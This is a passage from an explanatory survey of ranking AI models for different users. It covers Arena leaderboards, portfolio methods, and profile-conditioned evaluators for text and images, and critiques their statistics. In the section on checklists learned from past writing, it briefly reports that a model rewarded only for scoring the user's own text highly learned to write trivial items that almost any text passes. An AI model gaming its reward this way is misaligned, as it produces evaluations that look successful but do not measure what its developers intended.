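The published rankings suggest that an early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the failures. It was the favourite in the two largest categories, which make up 17% and 13% of the simulated users. At low dispersion, about 27% of all users would therefore be in these categories and favour the preview, but the pooled ranking puts it sixth. The 27% share is above the limits for the top four (25%) and top five (20%), but below the limit for the top three (33%).

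These users hardly seem neglected, though. In the larger category, their second favourite was the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the pooled ranking puts first. In the other, it was a version of ChatGPT-4o, which the pooled ranking puts second. In the 60/40 example, by contrast, the minority gets the three models it likes least. Local stability does not distinguish between the two cases because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, as it does in the votes themselves.

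The simulation also can't show that the method represents people with different tastes, because its groups were categories of prompt rather than observed users. One person may ask about both code and poetry, and would then belong to two groups.

Haghtalab and colleagues also simulated groups with random rankings, using as many groups as there were places on the list. The pooled list then failed for many values of k at low and medium dispersion, while the new method passed. The pooled ranking can therefore fail badly when groups conflict strongly, but we don't know how many groups of Arena users conflict that much. Giving each group's official favourite a place worked well when members of a group largely agreed, but failed at high dispersion, where members often had other favourites.

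### Portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a small set of rankings, which they call a portfolio, instead of a single ranking. They choose the portfolio so that almost every vote agrees with at least one ranking in it.

A ranking *covers* a vote if it gives the actual winner a probability of at least 1 − λ, where λ is a margin of error chosen in advance. If λ = 0.35, that probability must be at least 65%. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does.

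Finding the smallest portfolio that covers a given share of the votes, such as 95%, is a version of the set cover problem from computer science. Moondra and colleagues started with 389 rankings, made up of the pooled one and their 388 rankings for languages and tasks. Their greedy algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most remaining votes, and so on. They also used integer programming, which searches for the smallest portfolio directly. This takes much longer but sometimes gives a smaller portfolio. At λ = 0.5, it found a portfolio of four rankings, while the greedy algorithm needed five.

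At λ = 0.35, five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the pooled ranking. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the method picks the best ranking for each vote after seeing who won. Consider two rankings that are exact opposites, each nearly certain about every pair. Whoever wins a vote, one of the two predicted it, so together they cover 100% of the votes, even if people voted by tossing coins. Five unrelated rankings would do almost as well. If each is confident and has an even chance of putting the winner ahead, the probability that at least one gets it right is

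1 − (1/2)^5 = 96.9%

So the 96% should be compared with 97%, not with 21%.

The chosen rankings seem to make very confident predictions. When Moondra and colleagues tightened λ from 0.35 to 0.05, so that a ranking had to give the winner a 95% chance, the greedy portfolio for covering 95% of votes grew only from five rankings to seven. Many of the candidates came from small groups of votes, where the fit tends to produce extreme strengths. The original five rankings came from Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic coding and Romanian domain-knowledge prompts. These probably don't describe the five main tastes of Arena's users, since none comes from English prompts.

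The low figure for the pooled ranking is misleading in the other direction. Suppose every user has the same 60% chance of preferring model A to model B. A ranking that correctly gives A a 60% chance covers none of their votes at λ = 0.35, while one that wrongly gives A a 100% chance covers 60% of them. Coverage therefore favours overconfident rankings and counts noise as a difference between people.

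A fairer test would assign each new vote to a ranking before looking at the winner, perhaps by the language and topic of the prompt. Several rankings might still do better than one on this test.

### Portfolios of models

A list of models to try is more useful to most people than a list of rankings, so Moondra and colleagues also looked for a few models that would together satisfy most voters. This takes some guesswork because each voter saw only two of the 52 models.

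They start by giving each ranking a weight for each vote, in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual winner. Rankings that predicted the vote well count for more. They then calculate

chance that a model satisfies the voter = sum over rankings of (weight × probability that the model beats the winner)

The model that actually won the vote gets a chance of 1. A model covers a vote if this chance is at least 1 − λ. At λ = 0.2, the figures were:

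| Source of the models | Votes covered by the first model | Votes covered by the first six |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ranking | 10.6% | 20.9% |
| Integer-programming portfolio | 16.2% | 39.3% |
| Greedy portfolio | 29.5% | 61.1% |

The six models chosen by integer programming covered nearly twice as many votes as the pooled top six, and the greedy six covered nearly three times as many. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is first in both the pooled and integer-programming lists, with 10.6% coverage in one and 16.2% in the other, which is impossible if both figures use the same votes and the same definition of coverage. The coverage figures for each list were probably calculated using a different set of rankings to predict what voters would like. If so, much of the advantage comes from the change in measurement, and we can't tell how much comes from choosing better models.

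The integer-programming portfolio can be expected to have some advantage over the pooled top six. Three of the pooled six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding the second of them raised coverage by less than one percentage point. Someone who dislikes one version will probably dislike the others, and has more chance of finding a model they like in the portfolio because its models come from five companies.

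The two repairs give different results for the early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the low-dispersion simulation, both of Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithms put it in the top three, because many simulated users liked it best. Neither portfolio includes it among its first ten models, presumably because the finished version already satisfies most of the same voters. For someone who wants a few models to try, leaving the preview out seems more sensible.

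### Who still misses out

The methods need different information and fail different people:

| Method | What it needs | Who may still miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Category leaderboards | Tagged prompts and enough votes in each category | Anyone whose taste is unusual among people with the same task |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard | Many prompts with votes, to train the network | Users who want different things from the same prompt |
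| Locally stable ranking | Several votes from each person, and control over which models they compare | Groups smaller than 1/k, and unhappy users who want different alternatives |
| Portfolio of rankings | Votes grouped by language, task or something else | Users who can't tell which ranking suits them |
| Portfolio of models | The same groups, plus guesses about models that voters didn't see | Users whose preferences the guesses get wrong |

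A locally stable ranking or a portfolio of models might help the two tenants, if enough people share each one's taste. One model near the top would write good blunt letters and another would write good polite ones. But neither list shows which model suits whom, so each tenant would have to try several to find the right one. That may be a reasonable way to choose a chatbot for the next year, but it is a poor way to choose between two drafts of one letter, because a tenant who has read both drafts can choose without a ranking.

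## How an evaluator scores text for a stated user

A developer who wants to know which draft of a letter would suit which of a million customers can't ask them all, but can tell an evaluator something about each customer and have it predict their choices. In symbols, the average-user score

s(prompt, output)

becomes

s(prompt, output, user)

The Bradley–Terry formula can turn the difference between two such scores into the chance that this user prefers one output to the other, so the two tenants can get different verdicts. This approach is *profile-conditioned evaluation*, because the evaluator works from a profile, not the person. Two users with the same profile get the same scores, so the evaluator can detect only differences in taste that are reflected in the profile.

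### What a profile can reveal

| Kind of profile | Example | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | "Keep it brief", or a slider for creativity | Firm likes and dislikes, even ones that no past choice has tested | Whatever the user didn't think to mention |
| Demographic traits | Age, country, education | Average differences between groups | Differences within groups |
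| Past writing | Reviews, posts, emails | How the user writes and what about | What the user likes to read, if that is different |
| Past choices | Pairs of answers, with the preferred one marked | What the user rewards, including things they can't put into words | The reason for each choice, and whether it was chance |

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested several of these on PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations. Its participants first used sliders to say how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then rated models' answers. The researchers analysed 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. They started with a pooled model that predicts ratings from features of an answer, such as its length, and knows nothing about the user's preferences. Its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which an evaluator picks the output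 that the user preferred, was 65.8% (chance is 50%). Then they added information about the user:

| Information added | Change in pairwise accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Stated priorities, used in four different ways | −0.23 to +0.02 |
| Reasons the user gave for other choices | −0.17 |
| Personal feature weights, from the user's other ratings | −0.02 |
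| Written feedback on the user's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Taste for particular models, from the user's other ratings | +0.13 |
| Nothing personal, but a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

One problem with the sliders is that people give similar answers. Helpfulness and factuality averaged 90 and 89 out of 100, and a preference that nearly everyone states can't be used to distinguish between users. The sliders also left out length, which had the strongest association with ratings of all the features the researchers measured. People who gave a quality a higher slider score did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but the effect was too small to improve the predictions.

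Longer answers got higher ratings on average, but Chen and colleagues estimate that the strength of this effect varies stably from person to person, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If these personal weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. These people are hard to identify. Participants had a median of six conversations, and when the researchers estimated people's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the estimates correlated at only 0.02.

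An evaluator can learn more from a concrete request, such as "please make it shorter", than from a set of sliders for broad qualities. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

Profiles seem to help judge models more than they help a model fitted to thousands of PRISM ratings, perhaps because judge models are less accurate to begin with. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, gave OpenAI's o3 different profiles for a sample of PRISM users. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no profile, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a description of the user that o3 had inferred itself, and 64.2% with the user's written requirements for an AI's answers. Combining the last two with the user's numerical weights for seven qualities raised accuracy to 66.2%. However,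 these weights, called "choice attributes" in the paper, seem to be the reasons PRISM participants gave after choosing, which a real evaluator wouldn't have in advance.

Past choices were more useful than demographics. On a harder selection of PRISM comparisons, adding demographics raised the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 8B judge by 0.9 points, and adding past choices raised it by 4.2. With the 70B version, the gains were 0.2 and 3.1 points. *UXBench Pro* (2026) suggests that a profile may matter less once a conversation is under way, since the conversation reveals some of the same things.

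### A checklist written for the user

The simplest way to use a profile is to paste it into the judge model's prompt. Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *PREF*, have the judge write a personal checklist first. The method has three steps:

1. The model reads the question, without the profile, and lists the factors that a good answer should satisfy, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. It reads the profile and puts the factors in order of importance for this user, or gives each one a weight. It can also add factors that the general list missed.
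3. It reads an answer and scores it against the personal checklist.

The result is

s = Score(answer, given question, profile and personal checklist)

where "Score" is the judge model's own verdict and not a fixed sum. PREF needs no training signal, because all three steps are prompts to an existing model. The general list from step 1 can serve any number of users who ask the same question.

Step 2 makes only a small change to the list. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the general lists had about ten factors per question, and the model added fewer than one. About a quarter of the added factors were instructions to penalise something the user dislikes or avoids. Almost none of the general factors were, as one would expect, since a general definition of a good dinner suggestion would not include "contains no fish".

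Fu and colleagues tested PREF on 200 questions from PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user has stated a preference and one of four answers respects it. For instance, a user who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish. The accuracy figures were:

| Method | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 27% | 37% | 34% |
| One-sentence reminder of the preference | 84% | 91% | 88% |
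| PREF | 92% | 97% | 92% |

Most of the improvement comes from a single sentence telling the model to consider the preference. The figures in the first two rows come from the benchmark's paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the 4 to 8 points that PREF adds.

Another result casts doubt on how much the personal checklist improves accuracy. When the researchers left out step 2 and scored answers against the general list alone, LLaMA 3 70B was practically as accurate as before. An evaluator that knew nothing about the user could not pick out the dish without fish so reliably, so the scoring step presumably still saw the user's preference, as it does in the paper's description of the algorithm. If so, a large model benefits from reading the preference, and rewriting the checklist adds little. The smaller LLaMA model gained more from step 2.

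The benchmark also tests whether an evaluator follows a clear preference, with one right answer per user. Scoring is harder when every answer has something the user wants.

### One question, two tenants

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Both tenants ask for a letter about a broken boiler. One has told the evaluator that she likes to be direct, and the other that he hates confrontation. The judge scores the two drafts from 0 to 10 on four factors and gives each factor a weight from 1 to 5 for each tenant:

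| Factor | Blunt draft | Polite draft | Her weight | His weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says clearly what needs repairing | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Is firm | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Is courteous | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Is short | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

If the final score is the weighted mean of the factor scores, the blunt draft gets

(5 × 9 + 4 × 9 + 1 × 3 + 3 × 8) / 13 = 8.3

for her, and the polite draft gets 6.2. For him, the blunt draft gets 6.4 and the polite one 7.8, so the verdict is reversed. An evaluator that weights all factors equally would give 7.25 and 6.5 and recommend the blunt draft to both tenants.

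The verdict depends on where the drafts differ. Saying what needs repairing has the highest weight in both profiles, but it hardly affects the verdict because both drafts do it well. An evaluator that knows what matters most to a user can therefore still predict their choice badly.

With a weighted mean, a good fit can also make up for a mistake. Suppose the polite draft misstates the landlord's legal deadline, and we add accuracy as a fifth factor with a weight of 5. If the judge gives the blunt draft 10 for accuracy and the polite draft 7, the polite draft still wins by 7.6 to 7.5 for the tenant who hates confrontation. PREF has a rule that fitting the user must never excuse a factual error. A safer design checks accuracy first and considers taste only if both drafts pass.

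### A checklist learned from past writing

The tenants in the example told the evaluator what they like. When users haven't done so, a model can try to work out a checklist from things they have written. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to do this using real people's Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines.

The trained model reads some of a user's texts and proposes checklist items, each about one feature of style, structure or content. A consistency filter then tests every item on those same texts and drops items that the user's own writing doesn't reliably satisfy. A new text's score is

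s = number of items that the text satisfies / number of items on the checklist

The training signal comes from a text by the same user that the model hasn't seen. Other language models write imitations of it, and a good checklist should score the real text above each imitation. The core of the reward is the product, over all imitations, of

1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (score of the real text − score of the imitation)))

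where κ sets how sharply the reward responds to a difference. Each term works like the real text's chance of beating one imitation. If the chance is 88% against each of two imitations, the product is 0.77. The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model write several checklists for the same user and makes it more likely to write ones like those with above-average rewards.

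The comparison with imitations was essential. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a checklist only for scoring the user's own text highly, the model learned to write items that almost any text satisfies. On the Amazon reviews, practically every real text and imitation then passed.

With the full reward, in the version that also takes account of the real text's own score, the shares of texts satisfying every item were:

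| Text | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 93% | 85% | 83% |
| The most successful imitation | 91% | 77% | 81% |
| A plain prompted model's | 27% | 22% | 33% |

The checklists easily distinguish a user's writing from a plain model's, but only narrowly from a good imitation. They still do better than checklists from the same model without this training. On two of the three tasks, the untrained model's checklists gave the best imitations a pass rate equal to or slightly higher than that of the real texts. The untrained model also failed to produce a usable checklist for between a quarter and a half of users, while the trained model failed for at most 1%.

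An ordinary judge model given the same history did even worse on two of the tasks. It scored some generic Reddit posts higher than the user's real ones, and its scores for headlines had no clear pattern.

These results don't establish that the checklists are personal, though. The main experiments compare human-written texts with machine-generated ones, so a checklist could do well by recognising features that human reviews share. A model fine-tuned on real reviews passed 88% of the time on the Amazon task, compared with 27% for the plain model, which suggests that the checklists are partly detecting these shared features. Applying one user's checklist to another user's real reviews would be a more informative test.

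The method also assumes that people like text that resembles their own writing. This is reasonable for an assistant that drafts reviews in the user's name, but someone who types questions in hurried fragments probably doesn't want answers written that way.

### A reward model that reads past choices

Past choices are closer to what we want to predict. P-GenRM, from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. It reads the current question, the two candidate answers and some of the user's past choices, with both the preferred and the rejected answer for each. It can also read stated preferences if there are any. It then describes what this user probably wants in this situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified,

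(description, scoring) ~ R(question, past choices, stated preferences, answers)

where ~ means that the model R generates the text on the left, with some randomness, and the final scores come from that text. The description can change with the question, since the same person may want short answers while driving and expressive ones when chatting at home.

The training has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 writes examples of the whole process, and the smaller P-GenRM model learns to imitate a filtered set of them.
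2. P-GenRM has to work out a user's preferences from a few past choices. Reinforcement learning rewards it with 0.5 × (process score) + 1 × (outcome score). The outcome score is 1 if it rates the answer that the user chose above the other, and 0 otherwise. The process score, from 0 to 1, is a judge model's opinion of how well the reasoning covers preferences that the user stated, or that a model wrote where there were none.
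3. Training continues with a growing share of difficult cases, and only the outcome score counts.

The test was PersonalRewardBench, a selection of comparisons from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, filtered for difficulty and for how much they depend on the user. Pairwise accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter versions was:

| Evaluator | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, without a profile | 56.4% | 52.0% |
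| P-GenRM after the first stage | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| Conventional reward model, without a profile | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM after all three stages | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with repeated scoring | 75.9% | 68.1% |

An evaluator has to learn more than how to write plausible descriptions of a user. After the first stage of training, P-GenRM was no better than a conventional reward model on Chatbot Arena and clearly worse on PRISM. It outperformed the conventional model only after it was also trained on people's choices between answers. The process score contributed less than the outcome score, and leaving it out lowered the result by about one point.

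Repeated scoring means that P-GenRM evaluates an answer several times, each time with a fresh description of the user, and also from the point of view of similar users:

final score = mean of the scores for this user + mean of the scores for similar users

The best result came from combining 16 evaluations for the user with 8 for users with similar preferences. But 32 evaluations for the user alone did practically as well (75.6% and 67.7%), so most of the gain seems to come from averaging out randomness in the model's reasoning. Scores based only on similar users were much worse, at 66.9% and 57.7%.

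### A reward model that reads written criteria

The reward model in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) personalises its judgements using only the preferences a user states. A user writes something like "concise responses that are easy to read", and the model compares two answers by that standard.

Their training data began as 10,794 Arena votes on questions without a technically correct answer. The votes did not include the voters' reasons, so GPT-4o read each pair of answers and wrote some criteria that could lead someone to prefer A and others that could lead someone to prefer B. Each vote therefore yields two examples with opposite labels. For example, the long answer is the correct choice under criteria that favour detail, and the short one is correct under criteria that favour brevity.

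The model sees the criteria, the question and both answers at once, and returns a probability p that B is better. With y = 1 if the criteria favour B and y = 0 if they favour A, training minimises

−y × log(p) − (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

This differs from s(prompt, output, user) because no answer gets its own score. When Jia and colleagues trained a version that scored answers separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy on new topics was 71%, versus 96% for the version that saw both answers. They point out that a criterion such as "detailed" describes an answer relative to another answer.

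To prepare the model for imperfect profiles, the researchers also removed some criteria during training, added irrelevant ones, and replaced others with criteria that favoured the other answer. The resulting model has only 4 billion parameters but averaged about 95% across the tests, compared with 84% for GPT-4.1. It did equally well whether the criteria favoured the answer that the Arena voter had chosen or the other one. On new topics, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% in the first case and 89.3% in the second, apparently because it was biased towards the more popular answer even when the user's stated criteria favoured the other.

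The 95% can't be compared with P-GenRM's 73%, because the criteria model has a much easier task. P-GenRM predicts what a real person chose, while the criteria model matches a criterion to the answer GPT-4o wrote it for. No user stated these criteria. The result shows that the model can follow a stated preference, but not that people choose according to the preferences they state, and the PRISM results give some reason to doubt that they do.

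### From scores to a ranking for one user

With any of these evaluators, ranking models for one user is simple. Every model answers the same set of prompts, the evaluator scores the answers for that user, and each model gets its average:

score of a model for a user = mean over prompts of s(prompt, model's answer, user)

An evaluator that only compares answers can calculate each model's win rate against a common opponent, as the User-centric Subjective Leaderboard does. It has 522 real questions, six from each of 87 topics, with answers that the researchers collected in advance. A user chooses topics to suit their tasks and writes criteria to reflect their tastes, and the leaderboard ranks 12 models by how often they beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

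Here are some of the resulting ranks:

| Model | Default | Detailed analysis | Concise and easy to read | Creative and inspiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 12 | 1 | 10 |

The default ranking comes from a conventional reward model. The rankings for detail and for concision are almost exact opposites, with a Kendall correlation of −0.83. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so −0.83 means about nine in ten pairs of models swap places.

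This shows that the leaderboard responds to the criteria, but a leaderboard that counted words would also respond to them. A better test would be to compare the leaderboard with rankings that individual users made, which the paper doesn't do.

A win rate over 522 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance is much less of a problem here than when Gârbacea and colleagues ranked models from each user's own votes. If a user narrows the leaderboard to one of the 87 topics, only six prompts remain and the standard error rises to about 0.2. More prompts reduce chance error, but they don't correct an evaluator that is wrong about what the user likes.

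### Personal prompts as well as personal criteria

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers and found that 82% had "vibe-tested" models, meaning that they had tried them informally on their own prompts and judged the answers by their own standards. In the paper's automated version, a language model rewrites each test prompt as a particular user might phrase it, and judge models then compare the answers from that user's point of view.

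The prompts were 100 short programming problems. The four users were inventions: a beginner who wants clear explanations, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher, and an advanced developer who wants concise code. Each had weights from 1 to 5 for seven qualities, including clarity and fit with the user's way of working. If only one model's code passed the tests, that model won. Otherwise, the judges' weighted verdicts on the seven qualities decided. The table shows the first model's win rate in percent with the original prompts and then with the personal ones:

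| Models | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | 3 → 77 | 1 → 55 | 8 → 43 | 91 → 58 |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | 9 → 94 | 16 → 77 | 63 → 97 | 88 → 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B | 48 → 93 | 53 → 90 | 48 → 97 | 66 → 70 |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B | 54 → 54 | 62 → 67 | 53 → 62 | 38 → 54 |

The preferred model changed in 7 of the 16 cases, although two of those had been almost even originally. When the researchers reworded the prompts without adding anything personal, it changed in only one case, which had also been close.

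The personal criteria have a large effect by themselves, as reading across the table shows. On the original prompts, the answers were the same for all four users, yet GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% of the time for the advanced developer. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things like a tutor. The numerical weights explain little of the difference, since weighting all qualities equally gave similar results. The judges had also read a description of the user, and probably took "clarity" to mean something different for a beginner.

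Personal prompts made the users agree more. With the original prompts, the first model in each pair, the newer or larger one, won in 8 of the 16 cases. With the personal prompts, it won in 15. This is probably because a beginner now asks for an explanation in the prompt, and GPT-5.1 can write one when asked. If so, some apparent differences in taste became differences in task once the users said what they wanted, and the stronger model was better at most of those tasks.

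The evidence isn't strong enough to show that this holds for real people, though it would be good news for pooled rankings if it did. Six graduate students judged 32 of the comparisons from the point of view of the beginner or the advanced developer. They agreed with the judge models 89% of the time on the original prompts. Agreement was low on the personal prompts, but that result rests on only eight comparisons. Also, nobody in the experiment was choosing a model for themselves.

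## How an evaluator scores images for one person's taste

Someone who wants a blunt letter can ask for one, but it's harder to say what you like in a picture. "Warm" could mean orange light, soft focus or a cosy subject, and many people can tell which of two posters they would hang up without being able to explain why. Most personal evaluators for images therefore work from a few images that the user liked and preferably a few that they disliked.

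Examples of images a user likes contain a lot of information, but they don't show which part of it matters. If a user likes three watercolours of boats at sunset, the reason could be the medium, the boats or the sunset. If the same user dislikes an oil painting of boats at sunset, the medium becomes the most likely reason.

A simple evaluator could measure how closely a new image resembles the ones the user liked. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) tested several standard similarity measures and found that their scores correlated only weakly with people's preferences. This makes sense, because another boat at sunset resembles the liked images even if the user liked them only for the paint. The evaluators described below first turn the examples into a description of the user, in words or in numbers.

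### A profile with five attributes

*PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes each user's taste in words. The researchers asked 100 people which visual attributes mattered most to them and chose the five most popular: art style, colour, art medium, saturation and level of detail. Their evaluator, a model with 7 billion parameters, looks at a user's liked and disliked images and fills in one profile of likes and one of dislikes. It then scores two new images on each attribute, giving 4 or 5 points for a match with the likes, 1 or 2 for a match with the dislikes, and 3 for anything else, and picks the image with the higher total.

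Here is one of the paper's sample profiles, applied to two invented pictures of a harbour:

| Attribute | Likes | Dislikes | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | Manga | Graffiti | Manga: 5 | Impressionist: 3 |
| Colour | Blush pink | Powder blue | Powder blue: 1 | Blush pink: 5 |
| Medium | Digital painting | Acrylic | Digital: 5 | Acrylic: 2 |
| Saturation | Moderate | Vibrant | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
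| Detail | Fine | Soft | Fine: 4 | Soft: 2 |
| Total | | | 19 | 16 |

Picture A wins only because all five attributes count equally. If colour matters three times as much to this user as any other attribute, B wins 26 to 21. The profile records what the user likes, but not how much they care about each attribute.

Real users' profiles are also hard to infer. Xu and colleagues collected 288 terms for the five attributes, which allows up to about 630 million profiles of likes. A choice between two images can at best rule out half of the remaining profiles, so identifying one among 630 million would take about 30 such choices. With fewer choices, an evaluator has to rely on knowing which tastes are common.

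Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating 80,000 users. They gave each user a random profile, then had an image generator make the liked images, the disliked images and the two candidates to fit that profile. The liked images therefore show the profile clearly, and the evaluator only has to identify what they have in common.

The evaluator first learned to imitate worked examples that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had written for 60,000 of these users. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it with

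0.7 × accuracy of the profile + 0.3 × correct format + 1 × correct choice

Xu and colleagues measured a profile's accuracy by comparing its wording with that of the true profile, and by comparing images generated from each. Including this measure made the final choices 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate.

They tested the evaluator on simulated users with new profiles and on real users from Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between generated images:

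| Evaluator | Simulated users with one taste | Simulated users with several tastes | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, without examples | 51.2% | 56.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 92.2% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| PreferThinker | 96.4% | 92.8% | 65.7% |

PickScore is an average-user score trained on Pick-a-Pic. It does little better than chance on the simulated users because their profiles are random, so they share almost no taste it could predict. It leads by 2.2 points on the real users, but with 894 test cases that could be luck.

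Xu and colleagues attribute the result to Pick-a-Pic's labels, which they say reflect general preferences. PickScore also had an advantage because it was trained on the same dataset. But each label is a real person's choice, which is what a personal evaluator has to predict. If general quality explains most real choices between images, the simulated users are a misleading test because their choices depend only on private taste.

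The written profile seems more useful for explaining the evaluator's verdict than for reaching the right one. When the evaluator gave its verdict without writing anything first, its average accuracy on simulated users fell only from about 94.5% to 93.2%, and its accuracy on real users from 65.7% to 65.2%.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real tastes also depend on what an image shows and on the user's background. A profile limited to these five attributes cannot record, for example, that a user likes pictures of boats.

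### Criteria invented for each user

PIGReward, the evaluator that Lee and colleagues built, has no fixed list of attributes. It works in three steps:

1. One model looks at each of the user's past choices and writes an explanation of why they might have preferred that image to the other.
2. A second model reads these explanations together with a new prompt and two new images, and decides which criteria matter to this user here.
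3. The second model scores both images on each criterion, adds up the scores and picks a winner.

PIGReward can judge the same two images of a snowy mountain range with a wooden dock by different criteria for different users and reach opposite verdicts. This resembles the personal checklists for text, except that PIGReward has to infer the user's reasons from pictures.

Lee and colleagues had the first model write two explanations for each choice in a general dataset, one for the image the person chose and one for the image they rejected. They then trained it to make explanations for the chosen image more likely. They trained the second model on about 4,000 examples from GPT-4o, after removing those that ended in the wrong choice.

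The model's explanations for a user's choices are guesses. A model that can write a reason for preferring either image can also write one for a choice the user made at random, and the text wouldn't reveal the mistake. Using several past choices should help, because a real preference will recur more often than a chance one. Accuracy rose steadily as Lee and colleagues increased the number of past choices from one to eight.

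They also built PIGBench, a test set of real people's rankings. GPT-4o expanded each of 100 short prompts into four versions with different styles and details, an image generator drew all four, and people ranked the images by personal preference. Each person ranked 5 to 15 sets, and the dataset contains 75 such records. Everyone who ranked a set judged the same images for the same prompt, so differences between their rankings come from taste or noise rather than from differences in the task.

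The pairwise accuracies below treat ties as Lee and colleagues do in their main comparison:

| Evaluator | Pick-a-Pic | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, without examples | 48.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 46.9% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, with examples | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| PIGReward | 63.8% | 84.9% |

PIGReward's 84.9% on PIGBench probably comes from only 106 comparisons, 90 of them correct, judging by the reported percentages. That gives a confidence interval of roughly 77% to 91%, still well above the other evaluators' scores. Lee and colleagues had removed sets of images that seemed unlikely to divide people. This is a sensible way to test whether an evaluator can predict individual taste, but the result doesn't show how often differences in taste affect the choice between ordinary outputs.

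Pick-a-Pic is a harder test for PIGReward, which beats an untrained model of the same size by only about two points. The two papers' results on this dataset can't be compared directly, because PickScore scored 67.9% in Xu and colleagues' test but between 51% and 54% in Lee and colleagues'. The two groups must have selected or processed the choices very differently.

### A predictor trained on individual ratings

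*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) starts with ratings instead of descriptions. Its dataset, PAMELA, has 5,077 art and photography images, from still lifes to fashion and food, made by two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people rated an average of 365 images each on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", and each image has about 15 ratings. The final dataset has 69,904 ratings.

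The predictor, also called PAMELA, estimates the rating that a particular user would give:

predicted rating = f(image, prompt, image description, demographics, user vector)

Each person in the training data has a user vector, a list of numbers that is adjusted during training until the predictor's output fits that person's ratings. The vector can capture a taste that nobody has words for, but the user can't see from it why an image scored well. Maerten and colleagues also trained the predictor on two older datasets of people's ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

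A new user has no vector yet, so the predictor borrows one. The user rates 15 images, and the predictor averages numerical descriptions of those images, giving more weight to those with higher ratings:

taste profile = sum of (rating × image description) / sum of ratings

It then finds the five training users with the most similar profiles and blends their vectors. A training user's weight in the blend is proportional to e^(similarity/0.1), so someone whose similarity is 0.1 higher counts about 2.7 times as much.

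One weakness of the formula is that a low-rated image still pulls the profile towards itself, though less strongly than a high-rated one. With just 15 images, the profile may therefore depend heavily on which images the user happened to see.

*PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues) also describes users with numbers instead of a written profile. It treats each person's scoring function as a weighted sum of the scoring functions of a few basic types of user, so the weights describe the person's taste.

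PAMELA's pairwise accuracy on new users was 66.3%, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a strong average-user score. Maerten and colleagues seem to have chosen 15 rated images because that number worked best on the test users. With 5 or 10 images the accuracy was between 63.7% and 64.7%, and with 20 or 25 it was about 65%. More examples shouldn't make an evaluator worse, so the peak at 15 is probably partly luck.

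The borrowed vectors may even make predictions for new users less accurate. Maerten and colleagues trained a version without user vectors. Averaged over all three datasets, it was less accurate than the full predictor for users in the training data (71.2% against 73.1%) but more accurate for new users (71.9% against 70.6%). Leaving out demographics lowered accuracy for new users by only 0.3 points, which fits the earlier results for text and the weak family resemblance in twins' tastes.

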